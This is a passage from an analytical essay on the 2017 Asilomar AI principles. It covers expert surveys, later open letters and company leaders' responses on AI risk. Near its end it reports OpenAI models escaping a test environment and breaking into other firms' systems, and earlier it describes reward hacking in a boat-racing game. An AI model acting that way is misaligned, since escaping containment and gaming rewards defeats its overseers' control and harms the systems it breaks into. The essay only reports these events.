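Alexander thought the conference had been "wildly successful" at making AI safety a normal subject. The organisers had scheduled an afternoon on superintelligence among sessions on more ordinary topics, such as unemployment, so that attendees could tell their friends they had come for those. Researchers who had publicly doubted superintelligence then saw eminent colleagues applauded for urging open discussion, and heard others describe the grants they had won. In Alexander's view, this created common knowledge that everyone valued research on AI goal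 alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), though he added that this did not depend entirely on whether they actually agreed.

The remark is a joke with a serious point. Nobody can know something false, so if the agreement did not exist, the conference created only a shared impression of it. A shared impression can still make people less afraid to speak, because they fear how their colleagues will react. But it is poor evidence of what those colleagues believe, and so are the signatures. A reader who saw hundreds of researchers' names could easily conclude that the field agreed about superintelligence, although each person had signed all 23 principles at once and some, like Weld, had reservations about the ones on superintelligence.

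A reluctant signature may still be as useful as an enthusiastic one for breaking a taboo. A student who found Weld's name would learn that even a sceptic considered the subject respectable enough to sign a statement about it.

The list also gave outsiders the names of sympathetic professors, which the conference could not do because of its limits on reporting. It would have worked less well for showing ordinary colleagues each other's support, because someone who signed early would not see a colleague's later signature without coming back and searching more than 2,000 names. Its main effect on the subject's reputation probably came from the famous signers, whose names FLI displayed and other people repeated.

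Some signers of later statements have made the common-knowledge argument. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the speed of automated AI development. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Bengio and Yampolskiy had given similar reasons in 2017 without using the term.

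### What researchers said in confidence in 2016

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the best survey from the period. The survey was sent to 1,634 researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences, and 352 (21%) replied. They replied in May and June 2016, more than six months before Asilomar, so the campaign can't have influenced their answers.

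One question was about the long-run effect on humanity of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents divided their probability among five outcomes. The median answers were:

| Outcome | Median probability |
|---|---|
| Extremely good | 20% |
| On balance good | 25% |
| Neutral | 20% |
| On balance bad | 10% |
| Extremely bad (for example, human extinction) | 5% |

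These add up to only 80% because each is the middle answer for one outcome, taken separately from the others. The last row means that at least half of the respondents put the chance of something like extinction at 5% or more if such machines ever exist.

On another question, about 48% of respondents wanted society to give research on minimising the risks of AI more priority than it did at the time, and 12% wanted less.

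Grace and colleagues also showed respondents an excerpt from an argument by Stuart Russell. In MIT Technology Review, Dafoe and Russell described the danger as running a system more intelligent than the people who set its objectives, with results that may be unpredictable and irreversible. Of the respondents, 39% thought Russell had identified an important problem or one of the most important in the field, and another 31% called it moderately important. The remaining 30% thought it unimportant or not real. But 63% rated working on the problem now as less valuable than working on other problems in the field, and only 8% rated it as more valuable.

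Most respondents thought the problem was real, and most thought it was less urgent than other problems. Someone who held both opinions could comfortably sign principle 21, because it asks only for efforts in proportion to expected impact. Selman took a similar position in his FLI interview.

The survey's obvious weakness is that almost four in five of the people invited did not reply. If 48% of the 352 respondents wanted more safety research, that is 169 people. The share among all 1,634 could then be as low as 10%, if none of the others agreed, or as high as 89%, if all of them did. Neither extreme is plausible, because the survey team tried to keep people's opinions from affecting whether they replied. Grace (2017) explained in *AI hopes and fears in numbers* that the invitation offered payment and described the subject only as progress in the field. Recipients learned that the survey asked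 about extinction only while taking it.

The team also compared respondents with a random sample of 399 nonrespondents and found small differences. Nonrespondents had more citations and had spent an average of 11 years in the field, compared with nearly 9 for respondents, so the survey may somewhat underrepresent senior researchers.

FLI was among the organisations that supported the survey, and Dafoe, who had argued with Etzioni about expert opinion, was one of its five authors. These ties are a reason to check how the questions were worded, but not a strong reason to distrust the answers. In the survey, 63% of respondents thought the problem less valuable to work on than other problems, a result that an institute trying to show alarm among researchers is unlikely to have wanted.

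In a Slate Star Codex post about the survey, Alexander called it "a pretty good cross-section of mainstream opinion in the field" and preferred it to the earlier survey that Dafoe and Russell had cited against Etzioni. For that earlier survey, reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) sent a questionnaire to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. One group was people at a conference on artificial general intelligence, and nearly two-thirds of them replied, compared with 31% of everyone approached. People who attend such a conference are likely to take the idea of human-level AI more seriously than most of the field does.

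Etzioni's survey of AAAI fellows is better evidence about senior researchers than Grace and colleagues' larger survey. Fellows have usually made significant contributions to AI for at least ten years, whereas the median career among Grace and colleagues' respondents was six years. According to AI Impacts, 41% of the fellows replied, about twice the rate in the larger survey.

A quarter of the fellows Etzioni surveyed said that superintelligence would never arrive. Dafoe and Russell remarked that he could just as well have written a headline saying that the other 75% thought it inevitable. Etzioni asked only when superintelligence would arrive, so the answers are compatible with almost any level of concern among that 75%.

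### Why the signers were not a sample

Both surveys went to a known group of people, whereas nobody recorded how many saw FLI's page and decided against signing.

| Evidence | People approached | Replies | What it recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Etzioni, March 2016 | 193 AAAI fellows | 80 (41%) | 75% expected superintelligence eventually, 25% never |
| Grace and colleagues, May–June 2016 | 1,634 NIPS and ICML authors | 352 (21%) | Median 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome; 48% wanted more safety research |
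| Asilomar signatures, first year or so | Unknown | About 1,200 people whom FLI classed as researchers | Willingness to endorse 23 principles together |

Very different distributions of opinion can produce the same number of signatures. In a hypothetical field of 10,000 researchers, if 1,000 are worried about long-term risk, and 60% of them sign along with 4% of the others, the list has 960 names. If 6,000 are worried, but only 15% of them sign because they are busy or shy, along with 1.5% of the others, the list still has 960 names.

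Conference attendance gives a rough idea of the size of the field. Synced (2017), a publication that covers AI, reported 8,000 registered attendees at NIPS in December 2017. FLI's list a few months later had roughly 1,200 researchers, equal to 15% of that number. This comparison overstates the campaign's reach, because many signers worked in robotics or other parts of AI and would not have gone to NIPS, and FLI also listed law professors as researchers.

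The share is smaller when measured against the wider group of people who attended large AI conferences. AI Impacts' *AI conference attendance* reports a total attendance of 27,396 at the six largest AI conferences it tracked in 2018. The 1,273 researchers on FLI's list that August would equal less than 5% of that total. The real share was somewhat higher, because some people attended more than one conference. By either measure, the signers were a small minority of the field.

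Grace made a similar point about collections of quotations from worried researchers, and it also applies to signatures. She wrote that such collections showed worry was no longer a fringe view, but she found it hard to see how opinion was distributed without knowing how many prominent names there were in total.

Unlike the anonymous surveys, the signatures showed that researchers were willing to endorse the principles publicly. A respondent who told Grace and colleagues in confidence that AI had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe risked nothing by doing so. At least several hundred researchers signed in the first week, when their students, colleagues and funders could all see their names.

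### Two judgements from 2018

Two assessments of the field in Metz's *New York Times* article of June 2018 seem to contradict each other. Allan Dafoe, by then a director of the governance of AI programme at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, said that people could now discuss the risks of AI "without seeming like you are lost in science fiction". Etzioni told a conference in Palm Springs that worry about superintelligence was "very much a fringe argument" among AI scientists.

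Etzioni spoke from the audience after the debate between Brooks and Harris. Brooks urged him onto the stage, where Etzioni criticised Harris for three minutes. He said current systems were so limited that it made no sense to spend much time worrying about superintelligence. He also said the people who agreed with Musk were philosophers, social scientists and writers, not AI researchers.

Dafoe and Etzioni could both be right, because Dafoe was describing what people could say and Etzioni was describing what AI scientists believed. A subject can become respectable while most people in the field still think it can wait. Dafoe worked on the subject, so he was well placed to notice a change in how people received it, but he also had an interest in saying that it had become respectable.

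Etzioni's claim is partly right. The 2016 survey supports him on urgency, because only 8% of respondents thought Russell's problem was more valuable to work on than other problems in the field. But 39% thought it was at least an important problem, far too many to call a fringe. Etzioni was also wrong that no AI researchers sided with Musk. Russell and Legg had both warned of the danger for years, though neither necessarily agreed with everything Musk said.

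Hassabis took a position between the two camps, telling the newspaper that both Musk's and Zuckerberg's views were extreme. He thought the threat was not yet present, but wanted people to use "the downtime, when things are calm" to prepare for the decades ahead. His view seems close to that of the typical respondent in 2016, although as head of DeepMind he had much more power to act on it.

Metz was less sure than Dafoe that the subject was no longer science fiction. He wrote that superintelligence "still feels like science fiction", but also observed that people in the industry seemed to be moving toward Musk's point of view.

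### The missing public

At most, the signatures showed acceptance among experts and people who already followed the subject. Jack Stilgoe and Andrew Maynard raised this in the *Guardian* within two days of the launch. Their headline called for "messy, democratic discussions about the future of AI", and Maynard, who had been at Asilomar, knew how different the conference was from that. They also called the principles "Motherhood and Apple Pie", which fits this complaint because a statement that nobody opposes gives the public little to argue about.

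Blue and Hogan developed the objection at greater length. FLI had chosen Asilomar, where 140 scientists, mostly molecular biologists, met in 1975 with a few lawyers and journalists to write safety rules for research that combined DNA from different organisms. Many scientists remember the 1975 meeting as a success because laboratories became safer and researchers avoided strict regulation. Critics object that the people who wanted to do the research also decided which questions about it mattered. The participants discussed how to contain dangerous organisms, for example, but not who should own or profit from the technology.

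By 2000, even many organisers of the original DNA conferences doubted the model. They and others met again and concluded that it no longer suited biotechnology, partly because commercial interests had become so strong, and that such meetings needed a wider range of people. Blue and Hogan think FLI's conference repeated the narrow version, with the added problem that industry took part, including leaders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Facebook's AI research. They quote Paul Berg, who had led the 1970s effort, warning in 2008 that once corporate scientists dominate a field, it is "simply too late" for this approach.

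Blue and Hogan also name scholars who neither attended the conference nor signed the principles, including Timnit Gebru, Joy Buolamwini, Safiya Noble and Emily Bender, who are known for their work on the harm that existing systems do, such as discrimination by race and sex. Some of the criticism is unfair. They mention the Distributed AI Research Institute as an absent organisation, but it did not exist until 2021. Kate Crawford, whose later work on AI's environmental damage they cite, spoke on a panel at Asilomar. But one panellist, or the signature of a civil liberties lawyer like Romero, hardly made the conference representative, and nobody there had a mandate from the public.

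FLI would reply that it had offered the principles to start a discussion, not as a final text, and had let anyone sign. This is a good answer to anyone who thought FLI was claiming to have settled the matter, but a weaker one to Blue and Hogan, because the attendees had already voted on the wording before the public heard of the principles.

Recent polls in the United States give little support for the idea that the public would have dropped the longer-term principles, as Blue and Hogan's argument that talk of existential risk distracts people from present harm might suggest. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported that about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly the same share wanted the government to protect workers. According to *Views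 on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 70% of 1,001 voters polled in July 2023 agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. When students surveyed Harvard undergraduates the following year, only about 40% agreed.

These polls don't show what people would have said in 2017, when few had used anything like a modern chatbot. They do suggest that the public can worry about present and future harm at the same time, since most Americans now want the government to deal with both. But they don't resolve the democratic objection, because people can object to having no say in a decision even when they agree with the result.

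### Whether the campaign caused acceptance or recorded it

Much of the acceptance predated the campaign. Alexander had already listed prominent researchers with strong public views on the subject in a 2015 Slate Star Codex post, and Grace and colleagues conducted their survey in mid-2016. If 70% of respondents thought then that Russell had described at least a moderately important problem, FLI did not need to persuade the field of that in 2017.

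Safety had also begun to appear at mainstream conferences. Eight days before Asilomar opened, FLI's co-founder Viktoriya Krakovna published *AI Safety Highlights from NIPS 2016*, a report on that year's conference in Barcelona, which drew almost 6,000 people. Krakovna (2016) praised OpenAI's demonstration of reward hacking, in which an AI system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. Metz later described one example, an OpenAI system that learned to collect points in a boat-racing video game by spinning in circles and ramming other boats. A researcher could find this problem interesting and work on it without having any opinion about superintelligence.

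Krakovna's report on NIPS 2017 was more optimistic. She thought that near-term AI safety had become mainstream and that long-term safety was slowly becoming so. This was one person's impression, and she was hardly neutral, since she worked on safety herself. If she was right, attitudes changed in the year after the signatures came out.

The campaign is only one possible cause. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, a victory that leading researchers had expected to take another decade. DeepMind and OpenAI had both set up safety research groups by 2018, and jobs tend to attract graduate students' interest. Metz partly credited Facebook's scandals over privacy and misinformation, which had made the whole industry think about unintended consequences. FLI had also been funding safety research since 2015, and grants give researchers a stronger reason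 to work on a subject than a list of signatures does.

The signatures are also hard to separate from the effects of the conference. Bengio agreed in his interview that he had thought less about AI safety before he attended, so his signature reflected a change that the conference, or something before it, had already caused. Most signers had not attended, and the list might have been their first sign that people like Bengio took the subject seriously.

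Later surveys suggest that, at least until 2023, the biggest change was in how openly people talked. That year, a new round of Grace's survey got 2,778 replies, from 15% of those invited. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that the median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5%, the same as in 2016. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5% for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The *FAQ* acknowledges the worry that people unused to thinking in probabilities may say 5% when they mean something far smaller. But this would apply to both rounds, so it doesn't explain why the figure stayed the same.

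A median can stay the same while many of the answers above and below it change, and the people invited in 2023 came from six publication venues instead of two. Even so, if the Asilomar campaign had started a large shift in how dangerous researchers thought AI was, some of that shift should have shown up after seven years.

More recent surveys show considerable concern. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the opinions of 272 international experts, collected over three rounds in late 2025. Assuming business as usual, the experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of risk a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. The study's examples of a catastrophe were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. These are much less severe than human extinction, so the figures can't be compared directly with the 5% that experts gave in 2016.

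In the newest survey, reported in November by Sandle (2026) in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. Grace and colleagues did not ask about this in 2016, so there is no earlier figure for comparison, but wanting to slow or stop development goes well beyond wanting more safety research. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that expert surveys may attract too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential, and that answers can change substantially with the wording of a question.

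People no longer need a list of names to know whether it is acceptable to mention long-term AI risk. In September 2026, the AI researcher Paul Christiano warned of a "meaningful risk" that humans would irreversibly lose control of AI in the very near term, and several pioneers of the field publicly backed the warning (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). AI had become vastly more capable by then, which explains the change in acceptance much better than anything FLI did in 2017.

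In 2017, the campaign probably recorded more acceptance of long-term AI risk than it caused, though it may well have made people more willing to admit what they already thought. A survey could have tested this by asking researchers what they believed about long-term risk and what they thought their colleagues believed. If the common-knowledge argument is right, researchers' estimates of their colleagues' concern would have risen after January 2017, while their own concern stayed about the same. Nobody seems to have asked researchers about their colleagues' beliefs before the launch.

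## How the signatures were later cited, and what leading signers did next

After 2017, politicians and campaigners cited the number of signers as evidence that AI experts agreed, though they made different claims about what the experts had agreed on. Meanwhile, the leading signers had to decide whether to sign several further appeals, some of which called for much more than the principles had.

### California's two resolutions

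In April 2018, Kevin Kiley, a member of the California State Assembly, introduced ACR 215, a resolution supporting the principles. In Techwire's *Kiley*, an interview about the plan, he predicted that advances in AI would "shake the foundations of just about every policy area". Open States' *ACR 215* (2018) lists 73 sponsors and committee votes of 10–0 and 5–0. The Assembly adopted the resolution on 25 June, and the Senate adopted it on 30 August by 39 votes to none.

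The California Legislature's resolution contains all 23 principles and gives the signatures as the final reason for supporting them. The legislature described the signers as "more than 1,200 of the world's leading AI researchers", whereas FLI had called them only "AI/Robotics researchers".

In the operative text, the Legislature only expressed its support for the principles as guiding values for AI development and related public policy, and told the Assembly's chief clerk to send out copies. A concurrent resolution of this kind records the opinion of both houses and doesn't become law, so it gave agencies no new powers, and a company could break all 23 principles without any legal consequence. The Future of Life Institute called the vote historic but acknowledged in its announcement that the principles "do not establish enforceable policies or regulations".

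Supporters wanted different things from the endorsement. Kiley said in the same announcement that it would help to reinforce California's "competitive edge" in AI, while FLI's Jessica Cussins wanted new norms to "counteract dangerous race dynamics". The two aims are compatible in principle, since a state can compete without cutting corners on safety, but the text was broad enough that nobody had to work out how.

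Assembly member Josh Hoover introduced a nearly identical resolution, ACR 96, in June 2023. His version lists the signatories as 1,797 researchers and 3,923 others. The Assembly adopted it on 14 August by 74 votes to none, and the Senate sent it to its Judiciary Committee on 23 August. It went no further, and the legislative record lists it as failed. AGORA, an online database of AI laws, wrongly shows it as enacted on 30 November 2024, the day the two-year session ended.

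It is unclear why the Senate dropped ACR 96, as no organisation had registered support or opposition. On the day ACR 96 reached the Judiciary Committee, the state filed another completed AI resolution, which endorsed the White House's "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights", according to LegiScan's *SCR 17* (2023). Senators may have thought one set of principles was enough.

The California Legislature's committee analysis of ACR 96, which Assembly members received, said that "almost 1,800 of the world's leading AI researchers" had endorsed the principles. Its opening summary said the principles also had the support of "world leaders". The analysis stated that ACR 96 "does not speak specifically to the existential threat" in the Center for AI Safety's statement of 30 May, although the analysis reproduces principle 21, which mentions existential risks by name.

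The Assembly then passed ACR 96 on its consent calendar, a list of uncontroversial measures that members approve together without debate. The 74–0 vote therefore shows almost nothing about what legislators thought of long-term AI risk. Many probably read at most the summary, and the analysis described the resolution as being about something else.

### The pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute used the principles as a standard that AI developers had failed to meet. Its open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), quotes principle 20, that people should plan for and manage advanced AI with care and resources to match its importance, and describes the principles as "widely-endorsed". The signers complained that "this level of planning and management is not happening". They asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest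 model, for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly.

The 2017 signatures support only the first step of this argument, that advanced AI deserves a great deal of planning. A person could accept principle 20 and still think that developers were planning well enough, or that they weren't but a pause was the wrong remedy. Principle 20 doesn't specify how much care is enough, so FLI's claim that developers had fallen short was a judgement about 2023, and the 2017 signers had expressed no opinion on it.

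In May 2023 the phrase "widely endorsed" appeared in another California resolution, *AJR 6* (CalMatters, 2023), whose sponsor wanted the federal government to impose a moratorium of at least six months. The resolution never got past its first committee. By then FLI had cited its signers to the public, the Legislature had cited the signers in support of the principles, FLI had counted the Legislature among the endorsers, and a legislator had repeated FLI's phrase. Apart from some late signatures, none of these steps added evidence of expert agreement.

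FLI's letter criticized an "out-of-control race" but didn't cite principle 5, which is about such races, or make the argument more personal by mentioning that the heads of OpenAI and DeepMind had signed it. Instead, the letter quoted a recent OpenAI statement that developers might at some point need to limit how fast they increased the computing power used for new models, and replied, "We agree. That point is now." The OpenAI statement was probably the better text to use, because it was newer and more specific than Altman's 2017 signature and came from the company.

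The letter now has 31,810 signatures, more than five times as many as the principles, but its launch went less smoothly. The Future of Life Institute (FLI, 2023) explained that someone had shared the letter on social media too early, and that people had maliciously added others' names before FLI was ready. LeCun said publicly that he had not signed and disagreed with the premise. FLI also conceded that not all the signers agreed with the letter "a hundred percent", much as Weld and Bengio had not fully agreed with the principles in 2017.

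### Which signers supported the later appeals

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The center said it wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took the most severe risks seriously. Scott Alexander had credited the Asilomar conference with something similar, but the center made it an explicit aim.

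FLI launched its *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that this can be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". According to FLI's newsletter, more than 15,000 people signed on the first day, well over twice as many as have ever signed the principles. The total has since passed 134,000.

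The signers of these texts endorsed very different things. The principles set out values and aims, without dates or quantities. The pause letter called on particular companies to stop a particular activity immediately. Signing the one-sentence statement of May 2023 was compatible with work on almost any policy, because a "priority" can mean a research budget or a treaty. The prohibition FLI proposed in 2025 was more drastic than a six-month pause, but it applied only to systems that nobody had yet built.

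The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, pointed out that some of the loudest opponents of the 2025 statement believed superintelligence would not arrive for years. If they were right, he argued, a reasonable version of the prohibition would hardly affect AI development in the meantime. It would be a much greater burden for companies that had made superintelligence their goal.

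The table shows which of seven leading Asilomar signers put their names to the three later texts.

| Signer of the principles | Pause letter, March 2023 | Statement on AI Risk, May 2023 | Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis | No | Yes | Apparently not |
| Sam Altman | No | Yes | No |
| Ilya Sutskever | Not known to have signed | Yes | Not known to have signed |
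| Yann LeCun | No | No | Not known to have signed |
| Yoshua Bengio | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stuart Russell | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Elon Musk | Yes | No | No |

Several of the absences are better documented than those of 2017. Fortune (2023) lists Altman and Hassabis among those who did not sign the pause letter, and notes that Musk was missing from the May statement. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* reports that LeCun was also missing from the May statement. Enterprise AI World's *Several Top Names Call for Action on the Regulation and Prohibition* lists Altman and Musk among the notable people missing from the 2025 statement. The entry for Hassabis in the last column is inferred from a later blog post that urged him to sign.

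Tegmark, by then FLI's president, told the Associated Press that he had written to the chief executives of all major AI developers in the United States about the 2025 statement but hadn't expected them to sign (O'Brien, 2025, *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*). So Altman and Musk very probably knew about the statement and chose not to sign. That inference can't be made about most people missing from the Asilomar list.

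Only Bengio and Russell signed everything. Russell had been worried all along, but Bengio's position had changed a good deal. In 2017 he had objected that principle 10 promised too much about AI systems' values. Eight years later he set a far stricter requirement, saying that researchers had to work out how to design systems that were "fundamentally incapable of harming people". He also said that the public needed a much stronger say (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*).

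Several of the less famous signers also went further than they had in 2017. Selman, who at that time had wanted part of the research community to study existential risk, signed the pause letter, as did Booch and Gruber. Legg, Suleyman, Goodfellow, Norvig, Barto and Dragan signed the May 2023 statement. Barto's signature is among the more informative because he was retired and had no company to speak for. The pause letter is weaker evidence that its signers were worried about existential risk, because they also raised propaganda and job losses, and either might have been Selman's main concern.

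### Whether company leaders avoid specific demands

Altman and Hassabis signed the two texts that contained no specific demands on their companies, but neither seems to have signed the two that did. A cynic would conclude that company leaders sign when they don't have to give anything up.

OpenAI had released GPT-4 only days before the pause letter, so a halt to anything more powerful would have stopped its progress while allowing weaker competitors to catch up. TIME contrasted the letter, which lacked the signatures of the most powerful people in the industry, with the May statement, which the heads of the three leading laboratories signed.

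Musk's choices fit the cynical account less well. He signed the pause letter while, according to O'Brien, he was quietly founding an AI company to compete with those he wanted to pause. A pause would have done him little harm and might have helped him. But signing the May statement would have done him no harm, and he did not sign it.

Hinton, who was not on the displayed Asilomar list, is a clearer example of how a job can affect what someone says publicly. He left Google in May 2023, and Fortune reports that he held back from criticising any company while he worked there. He signed the extinction statement that month and the proposed prohibition in 2025. Some of the people who stayed at AI companies may also have been holding back.

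But someone can believe that a danger is real and still think a proposed remedy is bad, and people with no AI laboratory to protect made some of the same choices as Altman. Bill Gates declined to sign the pause letter because he doubted that asking one group to pause would solve the problem, then signed the May statement. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter, signed the other two texts but refused to sign the pause letter, which he thought was deeply flawed. He later decided that the letter had done harm, because opponents used it for years to mock anyone who worried about advanced AI.

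Altman gave a reason of this kind in 2023, when he said that the pause letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Fortune remarked that the later 22-word statement hardly had more nuance, but that statement did not call for a pause. Altman's objection was at least relevant, because "more powerful than GPT-4" is hard to define before anyone has trained the system, and FLI's letter gave no figure for it.

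A common defence of company leaders is that any of them who slowed down alone would lose out to the others. Suppose two laboratories must each choose whether to slow down or race. Both would rather slow down together than race each other, but each does best if it alone races and worst if it alone slows down. Each therefore gains by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get a result that neither wanted. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

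The prisoner's dilemma explains why Hassabis did not stop DeepMind's work by himself, but not why he wouldn't sign a call for a rule that covered everyone, which is the usual way out of such a dilemma. The pause letter's signers had asked for a pause that included "all key actors", and the 2025 statement proposed a prohibition rather than voluntary restraint by its signers. A leader who wanted to slow down but feared competitors should have found a rule that also bound those competitors attractive, unless they thought it would fail or do harm.

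Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, argued in 2025 that the statement felt good to sign only because it left out how to stop superintelligence. He thought stopping it everywhere would require a global authority with enormous power, which might be worse than the danger. He also worried about the requirement that developers first show that superintelligence is safe, because he did not see how safety research could proceed under it.

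Tegmark replied that people had rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to enforce. Scott Alexander defended stating a shared aim first and working out the plan afterwards, much as Greene had defended broad wording in 2017. Ball was more convincing on enforcement, because I-beams and factories are easier to inspect than computer code, but Tegmark was right that a demand can be reasonable before its details exist.

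In July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, a request by AI company employees for tools to slow development, came close to testing these explanations. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that it does not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told her that the signers he had talked to wanted only the option of a pause.

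If leaders object mainly to immediate costs, they could support this statement, and many did. Semafor reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both backed it. The launch-day copy of *Pacing the Frontier* lists the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta near the top, as well as Dragan, who by then led AI safety at Google. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* also lists Sutskever. Neither Altman nor Hassabis was among the leading names at the launch.

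Ball signed it too. He had joined OpenAI by then, so a cynic could explain his signature the same way as the others. But it also fits his earlier objection to a prohibition, which was that nobody had worked out how to enforce it. The statement's supporters wanted to build the means of enforcement first.

The evidence therefore fits the idea that company leaders avoid signing immediate, specific demands, but doesn't establish that they do so out of self-interest. Only two company heads in the table have a fairly clear record, and the texts differ in more than the burden they would place on companies. For example, FLI organised both of the appeals that Altman and Hassabis did not sign, while another group organised the one they signed in 2023.

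### What the company leaders said in 2025 and 2026

Fortune (2025) reported in November that Altman believed OpenAI already knew how to build human-level AI and had begun to look beyond it to superintelligence. His public position moved furthest in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into other companies' systems. Altman called it the first security incident he had felt "very viscerally".

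On 29 July Altman told reporters that he had discussed with White House officials "the need to pace it as the models get more capable". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) also quotes him as saying on a podcast that developers might have to slow down to give society time to adapt. The incident had forced OpenAI to pause some of its own training, so by then he had accepted a specific delay without any letter asking him to.

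He was still in the race, however. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that his main topic in meetings with the administration that week was a preview of Astra, OpenAI's most powerful AI yet. He wanted governments, not any one company, to have the tools and make the decisions about slowing down. This position is consistent for someone in a prisoner's dilemma, but it also lets OpenAI continue at full speed until a government acts.

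Hassabis made the more detailed proposal. On 14 July 2026 he called for an industry-funded "Frontier AI Standards Body", overseen by the federal government. It would test models before release, at first voluntarily, and its reviews could later become binding rules on access to the most powerful systems. In 2018 he had wanted people to use a calm period to prepare. His proposal is plausibly a version of that preparation, though he made it after the calm period had ended.

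*AI company heads should sign the Superintelligence Statement (by their professed values)*, a blog post published after the statement's launch, reports that both Hassabis and Musk have said they would slow down if they could. The post argues that there is "not much daylight" between these remarks and the prohibition, and calls it convenient that the leaders were so sure coordination would never happen. Musk's behaviour gives this argument some support. He asked others to pause in 2023 while starting a competitor, and was still running it when he did not sign the 2025 statement.

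The Decoder reported in October 2025 that LeCun had criticised Dario Amodei, whose Asilomar signature is unconfirmed, for warning of the dangers of human-level AI while building it himself. LeCun's record is the most consistent among the company signers in that he dismissed the danger in public and, as far as anyone knows, signed none of the later texts. This makes it more likely that he signed the principles in 2017 for reasons unrelated to extinction.

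Two other signers from the companies now lead work aimed at superintelligence. Sutskever left OpenAI and co-founded the company Safe Superintelligence. Suleyman, who signed the 2023 extinction statement but not the 2025 statement, took charge of a superintelligence team at Microsoft. Neither man has broken principle 23 by doing so, because it allows people to develop superintelligence for the benefit of all humanity, which both would presumably say they are doing.

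### Principles 5 and 23 as promises

Nobody appears to have publicly accused a signer of breaking principle 5 or principle 23 by name, so no signer has had to answer. This is surprising given how often people have accused AI companies of racing. Six months after the launch, FLI discussed principle 5 in *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* (Conn, 2017) and observed that developers had plenty of incentive to be first, because the winner would get the money, prestige and market power.

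Principle 5 would be difficult to enforce because it refers to safety standards, and there were no agreed ones in 2017. An accuser would have to choose a standard and show that competition had caused a laboratory to fall short of it. The laboratory could reply that it had met its own standard, or that it had cooperated by talking to its rivals about safety. Hassabis's proposed body would supply the missing standard, so he could reasonably describe it as an attempt to carry out the principle.

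*Pacing the Frontier* comes closest to admitting that companies have cut corners, though it does not say so. It says that companies work under "intense competitive pressure", and according to Axios its signers acknowledged that no laboratory could risk slowing down alone. Principle 5 implies that people will cut corners in that situation. Two of the signers, Dragan and Sutskever, had signed principle 5 nine years before.

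In September 2026, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws asked for much the same cooperation. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they called on all the leading laboratories to "work together" until progress on safety had overtaken the race to build more capable systems. They wanted the laboratories to immediately set up an agreed framework for pacing. This is a stronger version of principle 5, addressed to companies instead of the individuals who had signed in 2017.

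In early 2024 Musk sued OpenAI, which was run by Altman, a fellow signer, accusing it of putting profit ahead of people. The complaint resembles Principle 23, which requires that superintelligence benefit all humanity and not one organisation, but Musk relied on what he said were promises from OpenAI's founding. Days later OpenAI signed an open letter on building AI responsibly (Davalos, 2024, *OpenAI signs open letter to build AI responsibly*). It signed as a company, which no company seems to have done with the Asilomar principles.

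Principle 23 is about purpose, which is hard to prove, since a company can seek profit and sincerely believe that its products will benefit everyone. The 2025 statement sets conditions that outsiders can judge more easily, because surveys can at least roughly measure public support and scientific opinion. FLI's own poll found that 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable. Tegmark went well beyond this when he said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have subtracted the 5% who supported unregulated development from 100%, which counts everyone who was undecided or merely wanted some regulation as opposed to a race.

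Critics who want to hold a laboratory to its word now have better texts to use than the Asilomar principles. After OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment, several outside experts told Fortune that the episode might have crossed a threshold that OpenAI's safety policy called "critical". OpenAI had pledged to pause development at that level until it had better controls. Altman's 2017 signature committed him to cooperation and care in general, but the pledge was a written company promise with a condition attached, and critics could ask whether OpenAI had met it. According to Nolan, OpenAI had not confirmed whether it had crossed the threshold.
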